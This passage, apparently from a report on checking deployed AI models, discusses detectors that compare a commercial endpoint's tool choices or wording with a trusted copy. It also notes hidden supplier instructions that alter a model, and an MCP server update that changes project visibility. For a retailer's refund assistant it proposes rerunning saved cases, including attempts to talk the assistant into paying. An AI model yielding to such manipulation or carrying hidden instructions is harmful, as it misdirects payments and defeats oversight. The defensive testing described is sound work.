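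Detectors can also give different results for the same model. *AgentProv* (2026) tested nine commercial endpoints by comparing the model's choice of tools with that of a trusted copy, and found no difference at seven of them. Of two methods that compare text, one found no difference at only one endpoint and the other at only two. A supplier's hidden instructions can change a model's wording without changing its choice of tools. For the refund assistant, a change in who gets paid matters far more than a change in wording.

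A small difference can be material. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two versions of GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage software projects. If an agent asks for a new project without specifying who may see it, version 1.3 makes the project public and version 1.4 makes it private. Someone who went back to version 1.3 to fix an unrelated fault could publish confidential code, even though the agent's request hadn't changed.

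The retailer therefore needs to test the work that the approval covers after each alarm. If the model's log probabilities shift, an engineer could rerun several hundred saved refund cases, including attempts to talk the assistant into paying. If the results get worse, or if nobody can test the affected behaviour, the assistant should go back to only recommending refunds until the approver decides.
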